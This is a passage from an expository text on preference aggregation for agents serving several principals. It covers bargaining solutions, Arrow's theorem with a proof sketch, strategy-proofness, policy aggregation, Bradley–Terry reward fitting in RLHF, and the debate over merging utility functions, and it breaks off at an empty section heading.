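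Suppose Alice's mother will toss her coin as before, but the robot can no longer give Bob the whole cake. The Nash solution stays at (22.5, 15). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (24, 12) because Bob's maximum possible gain has fallen from 22.5 to 20, even though the original solution did not give him the whole cake. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and …* (2025) describes a family of solutions with these two at its extremes. The rules in this family calculate separate weights for each outcome, like an arbitrator who consults several experts and accepts the highest of their valuations.

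Under both rules, one person's good luck can hurt the other. If disagreement gives (0, 0) and the robot can buy the concert ticket, both rules make it toss a fair coin between buying the ticket for Alice and giving Bob the whole cake. This gives (37.5, 15), so Bob loses 5 because Alice likes concerts.

Peitler and Schlag object to both mainly because neither can come from a group preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Both can rank a coin toss above either of its outcomes. That doesn't matter if Alice and Bob only want a policy. The sum of scaled gains does come from such a preference for any one problem, but it can produce ties when the Pareto front is flat. In the ticket example with a disagreement point of (0, 0), all the Pareto-optimal lotteries tie, including the one that gives Alice the ticket for certain and Bob nothing.

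### Weights as exponents

Alice and Bob could also choose the exponents of generalised Nash bargaining directly, and maximise

(U¹ − d¹)^ψ¹ × (U² − d²)^ψ²

where the exponents ψ¹ and ψ² aren't negative and add up to 1. This is a *geometric* weighted average of their gains, and equal exponents give the Nash solution.

The *Geometric Utilitarian Theorem* is the counterpart of the theorem about weighted sums. For every Pareto-optimal point where both parties gain, there are exponents that make the geometric average as high as possible there. We can calculate them from the ordinary weights w¹ and w² that support the same point:

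ψ¹ = w¹g¹ / (w¹g¹ + w²g²)

and likewise for Bob. The formula reverses the earlier relation, in which an ordinary weight is an exponent divided by a gain.

For example, the point (25, 10) maximizes the weighted sum with ordinary weights 2/3 and 1/3, but other points tie with it. If disagreement gives (0, 0), the exponents are proportional to 2/3 × 25 and 1/3 × 10, which makes them 5/6 and 1/6. With these exponents, (25, 10) is the only best point.

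Small changes in the exponents also have small effects. As Alice's exponent ψ¹ rises from 2/3 to 1, Bob's utility falls steadily from 20 to 0 along the line 60 × (1 − ψ¹), whereas it drops from 20 to 0 all at once when her ordinary weight passes 2/3. In the earlier case of two people who divide €10, an exponent of 0.51 gives one person €5.10, while an ordinary weight of 0.51 gives that person everything.

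Like the Nash solution, this rule violates the independence axiom. Unlike ordinary weights, the exponents also depend on the zero point. The point (22.5, 15) has equal exponents if disagreement gives (15, 0), but exponents of 3/4 and 1/4 if it gives (0, 0). The theorem is as permissive as the one about sums, because each point where both parties gain has some exponents that fit it. Someone still has to choose the exponents, although equal exponents, unlike equal weights, mean something before we fix the units.

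### Rewarding whoever needs the deal least

Bargaining avoids comparing Alice's utility with Bob's, but it favours whoever has less to lose from a breakdown. For example, the coin toss by Alice's mother raises Alice's expected utility under the Nash solution from 20 to 22.5, though the toss has nothing to do with how much Alice likes or deserves the cake.

A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gives an example in which two people pool their money for one of several lottery tickets. Compared with not buying any, ticket *b* would gain the first person 0.025 and the second 0.24, while ticket *c* would gain them 0.005 and 0.86. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which is 0.0060 for *b* and 0.0043 for *c*, so the first person gets the ticket they prefer because they hardly care whether they buy one at all. Rescaling either person's utilities wouldn't change this result, which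 depends on the proportion of their gain each would lose. The first person would lose 80% of their gain if they bought *c* instead of *b*, while the second would lose only 72% of theirs if they bought *b* instead of *c*. If they could randomize their choice, they would still buy *b* about 57% of the time under the Nash solution.

The commenter finds this worrying for ethics, because if the disagreement point is that everybody dies, the weights would depend on who was most willing to let that happen. But without a disagreement point or something like it, the commenter sees no theoretically neat way to set the scales.

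A rule that ignores scale can also miss gains if we leave out some options. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide some tokens, and both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each of them half. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth €1 to Alice and €3 to Bob. Halving them is worth €50 to Alice and €150 to Bob, but if Bob took them all and paid Alice €100, she would gain €100 and he would gain €200. The post attributes the missed gains to the description of the options, which should have included payments.

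Payments measure both people's gains in money, but the same amount may matter more to one of them. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation over $5 million that would have changed the lives of one side, but the other was so rich that it wouldn't have had to disclose the deal publicly. The rich side asked for $4 million, arguing that because money mattered less to it, this would give both sides about the same utility. If a dollar was always worth four times as much to the poorer side, equalising utility does support this split. Maximising total utility would give the poorer side all $5 million. The Nash solution doesn't depend on how much more a dollar matters to one side, and would split the money evenly if neither side got anything without a deal.

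Economists disagree about what the numbers in a bargaining problem represent. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) observes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no concrete meaning. Rules that equalise gains, equalise losses or maximise the total assume that the numbers measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

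### Comparing people

Many economists have denied that comparing people's utilities means anything. In 1950, Arrow assumed that utility can't be measured in any way that matters for welfare, and that a person's ranking of the options describes their tastes completely. Pearce attributes this attitude to logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if we can verify it by observation. No choice that Alice or Bob makes reveals whose half of the cake matters more, so a strict positivist would call the comparison meaningless.

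In a second version of Pearce's kindergarten story, the children rank the options as before but feel differently about them. Four say they suppose *x* would be better and ask if they can go back to playing. The fifth would fall into a deep personal crisis under *x* and probably never recover. Pearce would then lean towards *y*. He thinks the strength of other people's feelings is meaningful even though it is unknown, so a sympathetic observer should make the best guess the evidence allows.

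An agent could set its weights from such guesses, and would not then need normalisation. But it would have to trust evidence that its principals could fake, such as facial expressions and people's own descriptions. It would also be vulnerable to *utility monsters*, Robert Nozick's term for hypothetical people who get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising the total means giving them everything. If Bob really enjoys cake ten times as much as Alice, a robot that compares their enjoyment correctly and maximises the total will give him all the cake.

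Barabo distinguishes many kinds of utility monster and argues that some are probably acceptable, while others are monstrous. The 0–1 scale rules out Nozick's original, because nobody's range can exceed 1, but it does so by ignoring real differences in intensity. A principal for whom the best and worst options differ only in the colour of the icing would get as much say as one whose life is at stake. A normalised utility function need not be a measurement of anything, though. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that we could accept that some people have stronger preferences and still scale them down for fairness.

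People who care about others can also lose out when we add up utilities. Suppose Alice cares equally about her own enjoyment of the cake and Bob's, so that her utility is the average of the two, while Bob cares only about his own. Alice's utilities are then 15 if she gets the whole cake, 20 if they halve it and 15 if Bob gets it all. With equal weights, the totals are 15, 40 and 45, so Bob gets the whole cake because Alice counts his enjoyment and he doesn't count hers. On the 0–1 scale, the totals are 0, 1.67 and 1, so they halve it. We could also leave people's concern for each other out of the sum, but then the robot would no longer be serving Alice's actual utility function.

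### Comparing moral theories

Comparing moral theories may be harder than comparing people, since theories have no feelings for an observer to estimate. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, favours halving average wellbeing if this quadruples the population, while average utilitarianism opposes it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask whether halving the average is more wrong under average utilitarianism than refusing to do so is under total utilitarianism. Several philosophers hold that such questions never, or almost never, have an answer.

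We could put total and average utilitarianism on a common scale by choosing a case where they agree and setting the stakes equal there, but the choice of case largely determines which theory prevails. Suppose we match them in a world with only one person. Real decisions involve billions of people, so the stakes would be far higher under total utilitarianism, and it would nearly always prevail, even for someone who thought average utilitarianism much more likely to be true. If we matched the theories at a population of 10¹⁰⁰ instead, average utilitarianism would nearly always prevail.

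A natural match can also let a very improbable theory determine what the agent does. Suppose a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining credence to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. Equal variance prevents this by scaling the second theory down.

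The objection to giving theories equal influence is that some may imply higher stakes than others. We can be unfair to Alice by ignoring how much she cares, but it is much less clear that we can be unfair to a theory. If a theory implies that a decision hardly matters, giving it more influence over that decision misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare. They agree that it can help someone who has to act when there is no fact about how the theories compare, or who wants to keep improbable theories with enormous stakes from determining every decision.

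## Limits from social choice theory: Arrow's theorem and misreported preferences

Every method described so far for setting the weights has an awkward side effect. If the robot scales utilities from 0 to 1, for example, adding the option to buy Alice a concert ticket can change how it ranks two ways of dividing a cake. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions. Later theorems extend this result to utilities that have no common scale. Others show that under almost any rule, people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

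### Arrow's conditions

Arrow considered a fixed, finite number of people who rank a fixed set of options, possibly with ties. He wanted a rule that turns their rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings.
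- *Social ordering*: the result always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group follows in every profile.

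No rule meets all five if there are at least two people and three options.

Majority voting does not satisfy social ordering, because majority preferences can form a cycle. The three friends in the last section ranked films in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and majorities of them chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If all rankings are equally likely, such cycles become more common as the numbers of people and options grow, though small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

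Other rules fail other conditions. Always copying Alice's ranking violates only non-dictatorship, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that always reversing her ranking violates only weak Pareto.

### Why there must be a dictator

Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any rule that has no dictator and meets the other conditions must sometimes produce a cycle like the friends'. The proof is simplest if neither the people nor the group is ever indifferent between two options.

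Independence means that the group's choice between A and B depends only on who prefers which. A set of people is *decisive* for A over B if the group prefers A when everyone in the set does and everyone else prefers B.

A set that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose a set is decisive for A over B, its members rank the options ABC, and everyone else ranks them BCA. The group prefers A to B because the set is decisive, and B to C because everyone does, so it prefers A to C. Only the set's members prefer A to C, so the set is decisive for A over C too. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.

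By the Pareto condition, everyone together is decisive, so we can look for the decisive set with the fewest members. Suppose it has at least two. We can then split it into two parts and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the set | A, B, C |
| Second part of the set | C, A, B |
| Everyone else | B, C, A |

The group prefers A to B because the whole set is decisive. Only the second part prefers C to B, and it is too small to be decisive, so the group prefers B to C. Only the first part prefers A to C, so the group prefers C to A. These preferences form Condorcet's cycle, which a social ordering cannot contain. The smallest decisive set must therefore have just one member, say Alice.

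So far, we have shown only that Alice gets her way when everyone else disagrees with her. Now suppose that she prefers *x* to *z* and *z* to *y*, while everyone else prefers *z* to both *x* and *y* and ranks those two in any way they like. The group prefers *x* to *z* because Alice does and everyone else disagrees with her, and *z* to *y* because everyone does, so it prefers *x* to *y*. By independence, the position of *z* can't affect how the group ranks *x* and *y*, so the group prefers *x* to *y* whenever Alice does, which makes her a dictator.

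Livson and Prokopenko also prove the theorem with ties allowed and show that some profile produces a cycle through all the options, however many there are. The group then can't even identify a first choice.

The argument relies on a smallest decisive set, which is guaranteed to exist only when the group is finite. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives a different proof and notes that with infinitely many people, the conditions can hold without an individual dictator.

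### Why Harsanyi's group escapes

Harsanyi's group ranks every lottery, respects unanimity and needs no dictator. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile of individual preferences, while Arrow's independence condition only restricts how the group's ranking may change from one profile to another.

Arrow wanted a rule for many profiles because someone may have to choose the rule before finding out what people want. The economist Ian Little objected that when tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new order needn't resemble the old one. His objection seems reasonable for a robot that already knows its two owners' preferences. A company that sells such robots is closer to the situation Arrow had in mind, since it has to choose one rule for all its future customers.

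Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng also published versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile in 1976. These versions replace independence with *neutrality*, which requires that if every person ranks *x* against *y* the same way they rank *z* against *w*, the group must do so too.

A weighted sum of utilities doesn't satisfy neutrality, because it depends on how much each person gains or loses as well as on which option each prefers. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights. Halving a cake instead of giving it all to Alice raises Bob's utility by 40 and lowers Alice's by 30, so the sum favors Bob's preference. Halving it instead of giving it all to Bob raises Alice's utility by 40 and lowers Bob's by 30, so the sum favors Alice's preference. Neutrality would require the same person's preference to win both times, because Alice and Bob disagree in both comparisons.

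Neutrality is hard to defend in any case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a transfer from rich Peter to poor Paul, and another from poor Peter to rich Paul. If both men always want more for themselves, their preferences about the two transfers are the same, so under neutrality, a group that approves of the first transfer must also approve of the second.

### Utilities without a common scale

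Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using utilities instead doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can compare different people's utilities.

To see why, suppose that the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, and that rescaling or shifting one person's function never changes it. Half a cake is worth 20 to Alice and no cake is worth 0. By rescaling and shifting her function, we can turn these numbers into any other two in the same order, such as 1,000 and 999. The group's ranking must stay the same, so it can depend only on which option Alice prefers, not on her numbers. Her utilities then add no usable information to her ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies.

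Alice's utilities do contain more information once we include a third option. Half a cake is two thirds of the way from none to a whole one on any scale that represents her preferences. But under independence, the group can't use this fact when it compares half a cake with none.

Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler (1977) and Aanund Hylland (1980) published related results for people with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. Peitler and Schlag cite these results as evidence that limiting the domain to such preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility.

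We could still apply Harsanyi's theorem to each profile and get a weighted sum every time. But unless there is a dictator, the group's ranking of two options must sometimes depend on what people think of other options, as it does when we scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1.

If people's utility differences are comparable, the plain sum meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities. A ranking based on grades can also meet them. Suppose an odd number of people grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks the options by their median grades. An option's median depends only on its own grades, so independence holds. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method along these lines, but they require a common language of grades, in which "good" means much the same to everyone. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that a close relative of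 Arrow's impossibility returns if people may have very different standards for the same grade.

### Ruling out some preferences

We could also give up unrestricted domain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears have to agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa prefers it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible, while Baby's order is warm, hot, cold. These preferences are *single-peaked*, which means we can put the options in a line so that each bear likes them less the further they are from its favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. The bears therefore choose warm porridge.

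Dividing a cake is harder. We know that each person wants more for themselves, which rules out many profiles, but this doesn't prevent cycles. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can divide a cake in three ways:

| Division | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Z | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Bob and Carol prefer Y to X, Alice and Carol prefer Z to Y, and Alice and Bob prefer X to Z. Under any division, two of the three people would gain by switching to another.

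Weakening social ordering doesn't help much either. Allan Gibbard studied rules that require the group's strict preferences to be transitive, but not its indifference. The only such rules that meet Arrow's remaining conditions are *oligarchies*, in which the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can veto a strict preference that goes against their own.

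### Whether other options are irrelevant

Most practical voting methods violate independence. *Borda counting*, for example, gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. With four options, a voter's favourite gets four points, the next gets three, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options ABCD and two others rank them BACD. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

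Independence rules out much more than odd results like this one. Suppose everyone ranks option B either first or last. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shows that independence and Arrow's other conditions together require the group to rank B first or last too, even if people are evenly divided. Suppose instead that the group ranked A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Everyone could then move C above A without changing how they compare B with anything else. By independence, the group would still have to rank A at least as high as C, although everyone now prefers C to A.

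Arrow defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought the choice among the surviving candidates shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead one. But this example changes the *menu*, the set of available options, and keeps the voters' preferences fixed, whereas independence compares different preferences over the same options.

Peitler and Schlag's rules in the last section separate these two ideas. Their version of independence excludes preferences about options that aren't on the menu, and *menu independence* means that the menu doesn't affect how the group ranks two options. Arrow assumes menu independence without stating it, because in his framework the group uses a single ranking to choose from every menu. With both premises, we can reduce the menu to any two options without changing their ranking, so only people's preferences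 between those two matter.

Sen gave an example against menu independence. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two, so whether the guest prefers taking an apple to taking nothing depends on the menu. Peitler and Schlag suggest that what is fair for a group may likewise depend on what else is available. We could reply, as Broome did for the patient who loses a fair toss, that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes. But if every change of menu changes the outcomes, menu independence no longer rules anything out.

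Pearce's kindergarten story, in which four children would each gain one toy and a fifth would die, is often relevant to debates about independence. It shows that the children's rankings leave out most of what matters. Independence holds trivially in the story because there are only two options, so there are no other alternatives to ignore. Peitler and Schlag had to add unavailable options, in which one of the other children dies, to turn it into an objection to independence.

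Pearce also argues that a rational observer who knows only people's rankings should violate independence. He treats a ranking as evidence of how people would experience each option. If Alice ranks ten options between *x* and *y* and Bob ranks none there, the difference between experiencing *x* and *y* is probably larger for Alice. Sen was more cautious, because many options can fit into a small gap, and a large gap may be empty by chance. This is a reason to treat the evidence as weak, but not to ignore it.

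Some judgments about fairness also need information about options other than the ones being compared. In an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Neither envies the other if each likes their own basket at least as much as the other's, so to check for envy we need to know how they feel about swapping baskets. A group that favours divisions without envy therefore has to consider the swap even when comparing the present division with a third one.

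### Rules that reward lying

In the Borda example, the first voter might move B to the bottom of their ranking to make A win, without having changed their mind. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was only for honest people.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule chooses one option from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, it is strategy-proof only if it has a dictator. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that voting rules should satisfy independence because rules without it are easy to manipulate.

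Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any kind of report, including utilities and grades. If nobody is a dictator and at least three outcomes are possible, someone's best report must sometimes depend on what the others report.

Suppose Alice and Bob report utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and the robot chooses the option with the highest total:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Honest total | Total if Alice reports 0.1 for Y |
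|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| W | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If both are honest, the robot chooses Y, which is worth 0.5 to Alice. If she instead reports anything below 0.3 for Y, the robot chooses X, which is worth 1 to her. The scaling stops her from multiplying all her utilities by a thousand, but she can still misreport her utilities for options between her best and worst.

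Bob can exaggerate too. Suppose Alice reports 1 for X and 0 for everything else, while Bob reports 1 for Y and Z and 0 for X and W. X, Y and Z then tie. If the robot breaks the tie at random, Alice expects 0.5, the same as when both report honestly, and Bob expects 0.63 instead of 0.8. Neither can do better by changing only their own report, although getting Y for certain would be better for Bob and no worse for Alice.

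Choosing by lottery can make it safe to report preferences honestly, but it can also leave everyone worse off. In 1980, Hylland proved a theorem about rules that use reported utilities and may choose a lottery over at least three options. If such a rule is strategy-proof and always chooses everyone's favourite option when there is one, it must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and chooses that person's favourite. With equal probabilities, Alice and Bob toss a coin for the whole cake and get an expected utility of 15 each, although halving it would give them 20 each. But the theorem assumes that they might have any preferences. If the robot already knows that both like cake, it can halve the cake without asking them.

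When people disagree about facts, they can misreport their beliefs as well as their wishes. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, describe a theorem by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont about rules that choose acts. A strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must be a dictatorship in each state of the world, so the result in every state is some person's favourite. In the bet on the cake's colour, for example, Alice and Bob could agree in advance that she decides what happens to a red cake and he decides what happens to a green one. Neither would have a reason to lie, but they would never halve the cake.

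Even people who want the same thing may misreport their beliefs, which makes extreme reports poor evidence of extreme beliefs. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, two people invest a shared fund and have the same logarithmic utility for its value. The fund is divided between two possible events in proportion to the average of the probabilities they report. Suppose Alice believes the first event has a probability of 0.4 and Bob believes it is 0.7. Honest reports would average 0.55, but each wants the average to match their own belief. Alice therefore lowers her report and Bob raises his until she reports 0, he reports 1, and the average is 0.5.

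### Voting on policies

Voting methods need a list of options to rank, but an agent may have infinitely many policies. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, in *Policy Aggregation* (2024), solve this problem by measuring volumes. Each policy gives every combination of state and action some share of the agent's time, and the possible sets of shares form a convex body. We can score a policy for Alice by the fraction of the body's volume that represents policies she likes no better. This is the chance that she likes the policy at least as much as one picked at random from the body, so doubling her rewards doesn't change the score.

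In the original cake problem, the body is a triangle whose corners stand for giving Alice the whole cake, halving it, and giving Bob the whole cake. Two thirds of the triangle is worse for Alice than halving, and a different, overlapping two thirds is worse for Bob. Halving therefore scores 2/3 for each of them, while giving Alice the whole cake scores 1 for her and 0 for Bob.

Several voting methods then apply to policies:

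- *Borda counting* chooses the policy with the highest total score.
- *Approval voting* counts a person as approving of any policy that scores at least, say, 90% for them, and chooses the one with the most approvals.
- The *proportional veto core* lets any fraction of the people block the same fraction of the policies. For example, it excludes a policy if 60% of the people all prefer slightly more than 40% of the policy space to it.
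- *Quantile fairness* makes the lowest individual score as high as possible.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always scores at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, for everyone. The centre of the body is one such policy, but it ignores everyone's preferences, so quantile fairness can usually do much better. Quantile fairness can also be computed in practice, given good estimates of volume. Approval voting with a threshold above 7/8 is NP-hard, so Alamdari and colleagues used an optimisation method that can be slow in the worst case.

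The experiments tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches over five warehouses. An unwatched warehouse may become risky and then have an incident, and the inspector can visit only one at a time. Each person cares about certain warehouses, and a random factor multiplies their penalties. One test had five people who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten people who cared about random subsets. The table gives averages over ten runs, with utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the comparison. The Gini index is 0 if everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the utilities, and a higher value is better.

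| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum utility | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Approval at 80% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

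Quantile fairness gave the most equal results, and Borda counting was nearly as equal. The rule that maximised total utility almost ignored one person, but it added up the original rewards, including the arbitrary factors. Scaling each utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding them would also remove those factors, so the experiment doesn't show that voting works better than scaling.

Volumes also depend on how we describe the available actions. Suppose the robot can give Alice the whole cake either on a plate or in a box, and we count these as two actions. Halving the cake now scores 4/9 for Alice and 8/9 for Bob, because Alice gets the whole cake in more of the policy space. Quantile fairness compensates by giving her the whole cake about 27% of the time and halving it otherwise. Equal variance has the same weakness, but 0–1 scaling does not.

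Alamdari and colleagues expect that a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds for policies. They think lying would be difficult in practice if the agent inferred people's rewards from their behaviour, because a liar would have to behave in a way that misled the agent as intended.

### One reward learned from many people

Developers of language models often combine preferences without choosing a voting rule. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, many people compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a single reward function to all the comparisons. They then train the model to produce responses with high rewards. A common way to fit the rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* is

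σ(*rₐ* − *r_b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r_b* − *rₐ*))

where *rₐ* and *r_b* are the rewards.

If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the fraction of people who prefer *a* to *b*. At the best fit, a small change in *rₐ* can't make the observed comparisons more likely, which requires that

the sum of σ(*rₐ* − *r_b*) over all other responses *b* = the sum of *p*(*a*, *b*) over the same responses

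The right-hand side is the Borda score of *a*, the average number of responses that people rank below it. If we add ½ to both sides for comparing *a* with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order ABC, and the other 40% rank them BCA. A's Borda score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4. B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to both others. Under the fitted model, a person has a 42% chance of preferring A to B, but the true figure is 60%. A would get a higher reward than B if C were removed, or if people compared A with B often enough and rarely saw C. The choice of which pairs to show people therefore affects whose preferences prevail.

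Whether B is the better choice depends on how much the majority values it. Suppose the 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. If the majority value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, the average utility is 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If they value B at only 0.1, the average is 0.46 for B and still 0.6 for A. Everyone's answers to the comparisons are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those answers can distinguish them.

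The majority can also get A by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B. B's score then falls to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, while A's stays at 1.2. The model learns to prefer A, but it also learns to prefer C to B, even though nobody does.

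## Whether an agent must merge its utility functions at all

Every way of setting the weights has drawbacks, so an agent might try to do without them by keeping its utility functions separate and settling each conflict as it comes. *A fungibility theorem* argues that such an agent misses out on things it values.

### The case for merging

Nisan wrote the post for people who don't already maximise expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives them no reason to start, because it only describes people who satisfy its axioms. Following any single utility function would also mean acting against some of their preferences. Nisan's deliberately silly example is a child who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. These preferences form a cycle, so every utility function conflicts with at least one of them.

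The argument offers such people something in return. It has four premises:

1. You care about several things, such as your own welfare, your family's and everyone's, and for each of them a number measures how well it goes in any possible history.
2. When only one of these values is at stake, you want its expected value to be as high as possible.
3. You can commit today to a policy for the rest of your life, and you can pick that policy at random if you like.
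4. You don't want to follow a policy if another one would do better by one of your values and no worse by the rest.

The fourth premise requires your policy to be Pareto-optimal, with values in place of principals. By the weighted-sum theorem, any such policy maximises some weighted sum of your values. So if your present policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum, you could switch to one that does and that is better by at least one of your values and worse by none.

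Nisan applies this to charitable giving. A small donor who splits their money between charities usually isn't maximising any weighted sum, because their donations are too small to change how much good the next euro does at each charity. With a few caveats, Nisan advises them to give everything to the best charity.

### Choosing well without fixed weights

Wei Dai and other commenters objected that the weights may depend on the options. A person could treat their values as parties to a negotiation and apply either the Nash bargaining solution or Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule to each decision. Each choice would then be Pareto-optimal without fixed weights.

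Suppose an agent has two values and always maximises their product, as the Nash solution does when the disagreement point is (0, 0). On some days it can divide its time between a project worth 30 by the first value and one worth 10 by the second. On other days the first project is worth 10 and the second is worth 30.

| Kind of day | Nash solution | Implied weights | Result with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
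| 30 for the first value or 10 for the second | (15, 5) | 1/4 and 3/4 | (30, 0) |
| 10 for the first value or 30 for the second | (5, 15) | 3/4 and 1/4 | (0, 30) |
| Average, if both are equally common | (10, 10) | – | (15, 15) |

Each day's choice is Pareto-optimal on its own, but the agent would satisfy both values better by using equal weights every day. Nisan made this point in reply to Dai. Once the agent has a prior over the options it will face, its bargaining rule is a policy that another policy dominates. Armstrong's two players lost out in the same way by waiting to bargain until they knew which game they were in.

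Dai answered that the agent could apply the bargaining rule once, to its whole future. If both kinds of day are equally likely, the Nash solution then gives (15, 15), so the agent loses nothing. But if 90% of days are of the first kind, the solution gives an average of (18, 6), with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. If 90% are of the second kind, the weights are reversed. This agent always follows a Pareto-optimal policy, so Nisan's argument gives it no reason to change, even though no single weighted sum describes what it would do under every prior.

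Dai also pointed out that we may not know the weights until we have already made the choice. To get them from a bargaining rule, we would have to work out the Pareto front, pick a point on it and read off the weights from the slope there. An agent programmed with those weights would only find the same point again. Another commenter replied that people can often agree on weights first. Two friends who buy a lottery ticket together could put their utilities on one scale and weight them by how much each friend paid. That works, but the weights come from the friends' idea of what is fair rather than from the theorem.

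Nisan and Dai eventually traced part of their disagreement to the difference between a policy and the method of choosing it. An agent's policy can maximise a weighted sum of its utility functions even if the agent never calculates that sum.

### Past or present beliefs

The reply about priors also assumes that the agent commits early enough. Suppose it hasn't yet committed when it learns that it has only one day left, a day of the first kind. Under its old beliefs, (30, 0) was part of a plan that was better for both values than bargaining afresh each day. But given what it now believes, switching from (15, 5) to (30, 0) gives the second value 5 less, so the switch isn't a Pareto improvement.

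Nisan accepts this point in a note added to the post. Which weighted sums look like improvements depends on what you believe, and it isn't clear whether you should use your present beliefs or your earlier ones. The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that can choose its policy before it learns anything, such as a robot whose owners are still deciding how to program it. It is less convincing for a person halfway through life, who has no obvious starting point from which to choose a policy.

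### Food and water

The second premise is also more demanding than it looks. One commenter imagines someone who needs both food and water to survive and can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. If they toss a coin to decide which one to take 1,000 units of, they expect 500 units of each, which is more than 100 of each. But they will die after about a day, whereas 100 units of each would have kept them alive for 100 days.

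Such a person does want more food when the amount of water is fixed, but the premise requires them to care only about the expected amount of food whenever the expected amount of water stays the same, even if they only ever get food when they have no water. Food and water fail this test because they are both means to survival, which should be on the list instead. A commenter doubted that the things people usually think of as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone else's, would pass it either.

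Alice and Bob don't have this problem, because each person's utility function already covers everything that person cares about. If Alice cares whether she and Bob get cake on the same day, her utility function includes that.

### An agent that moves only when everyone approves

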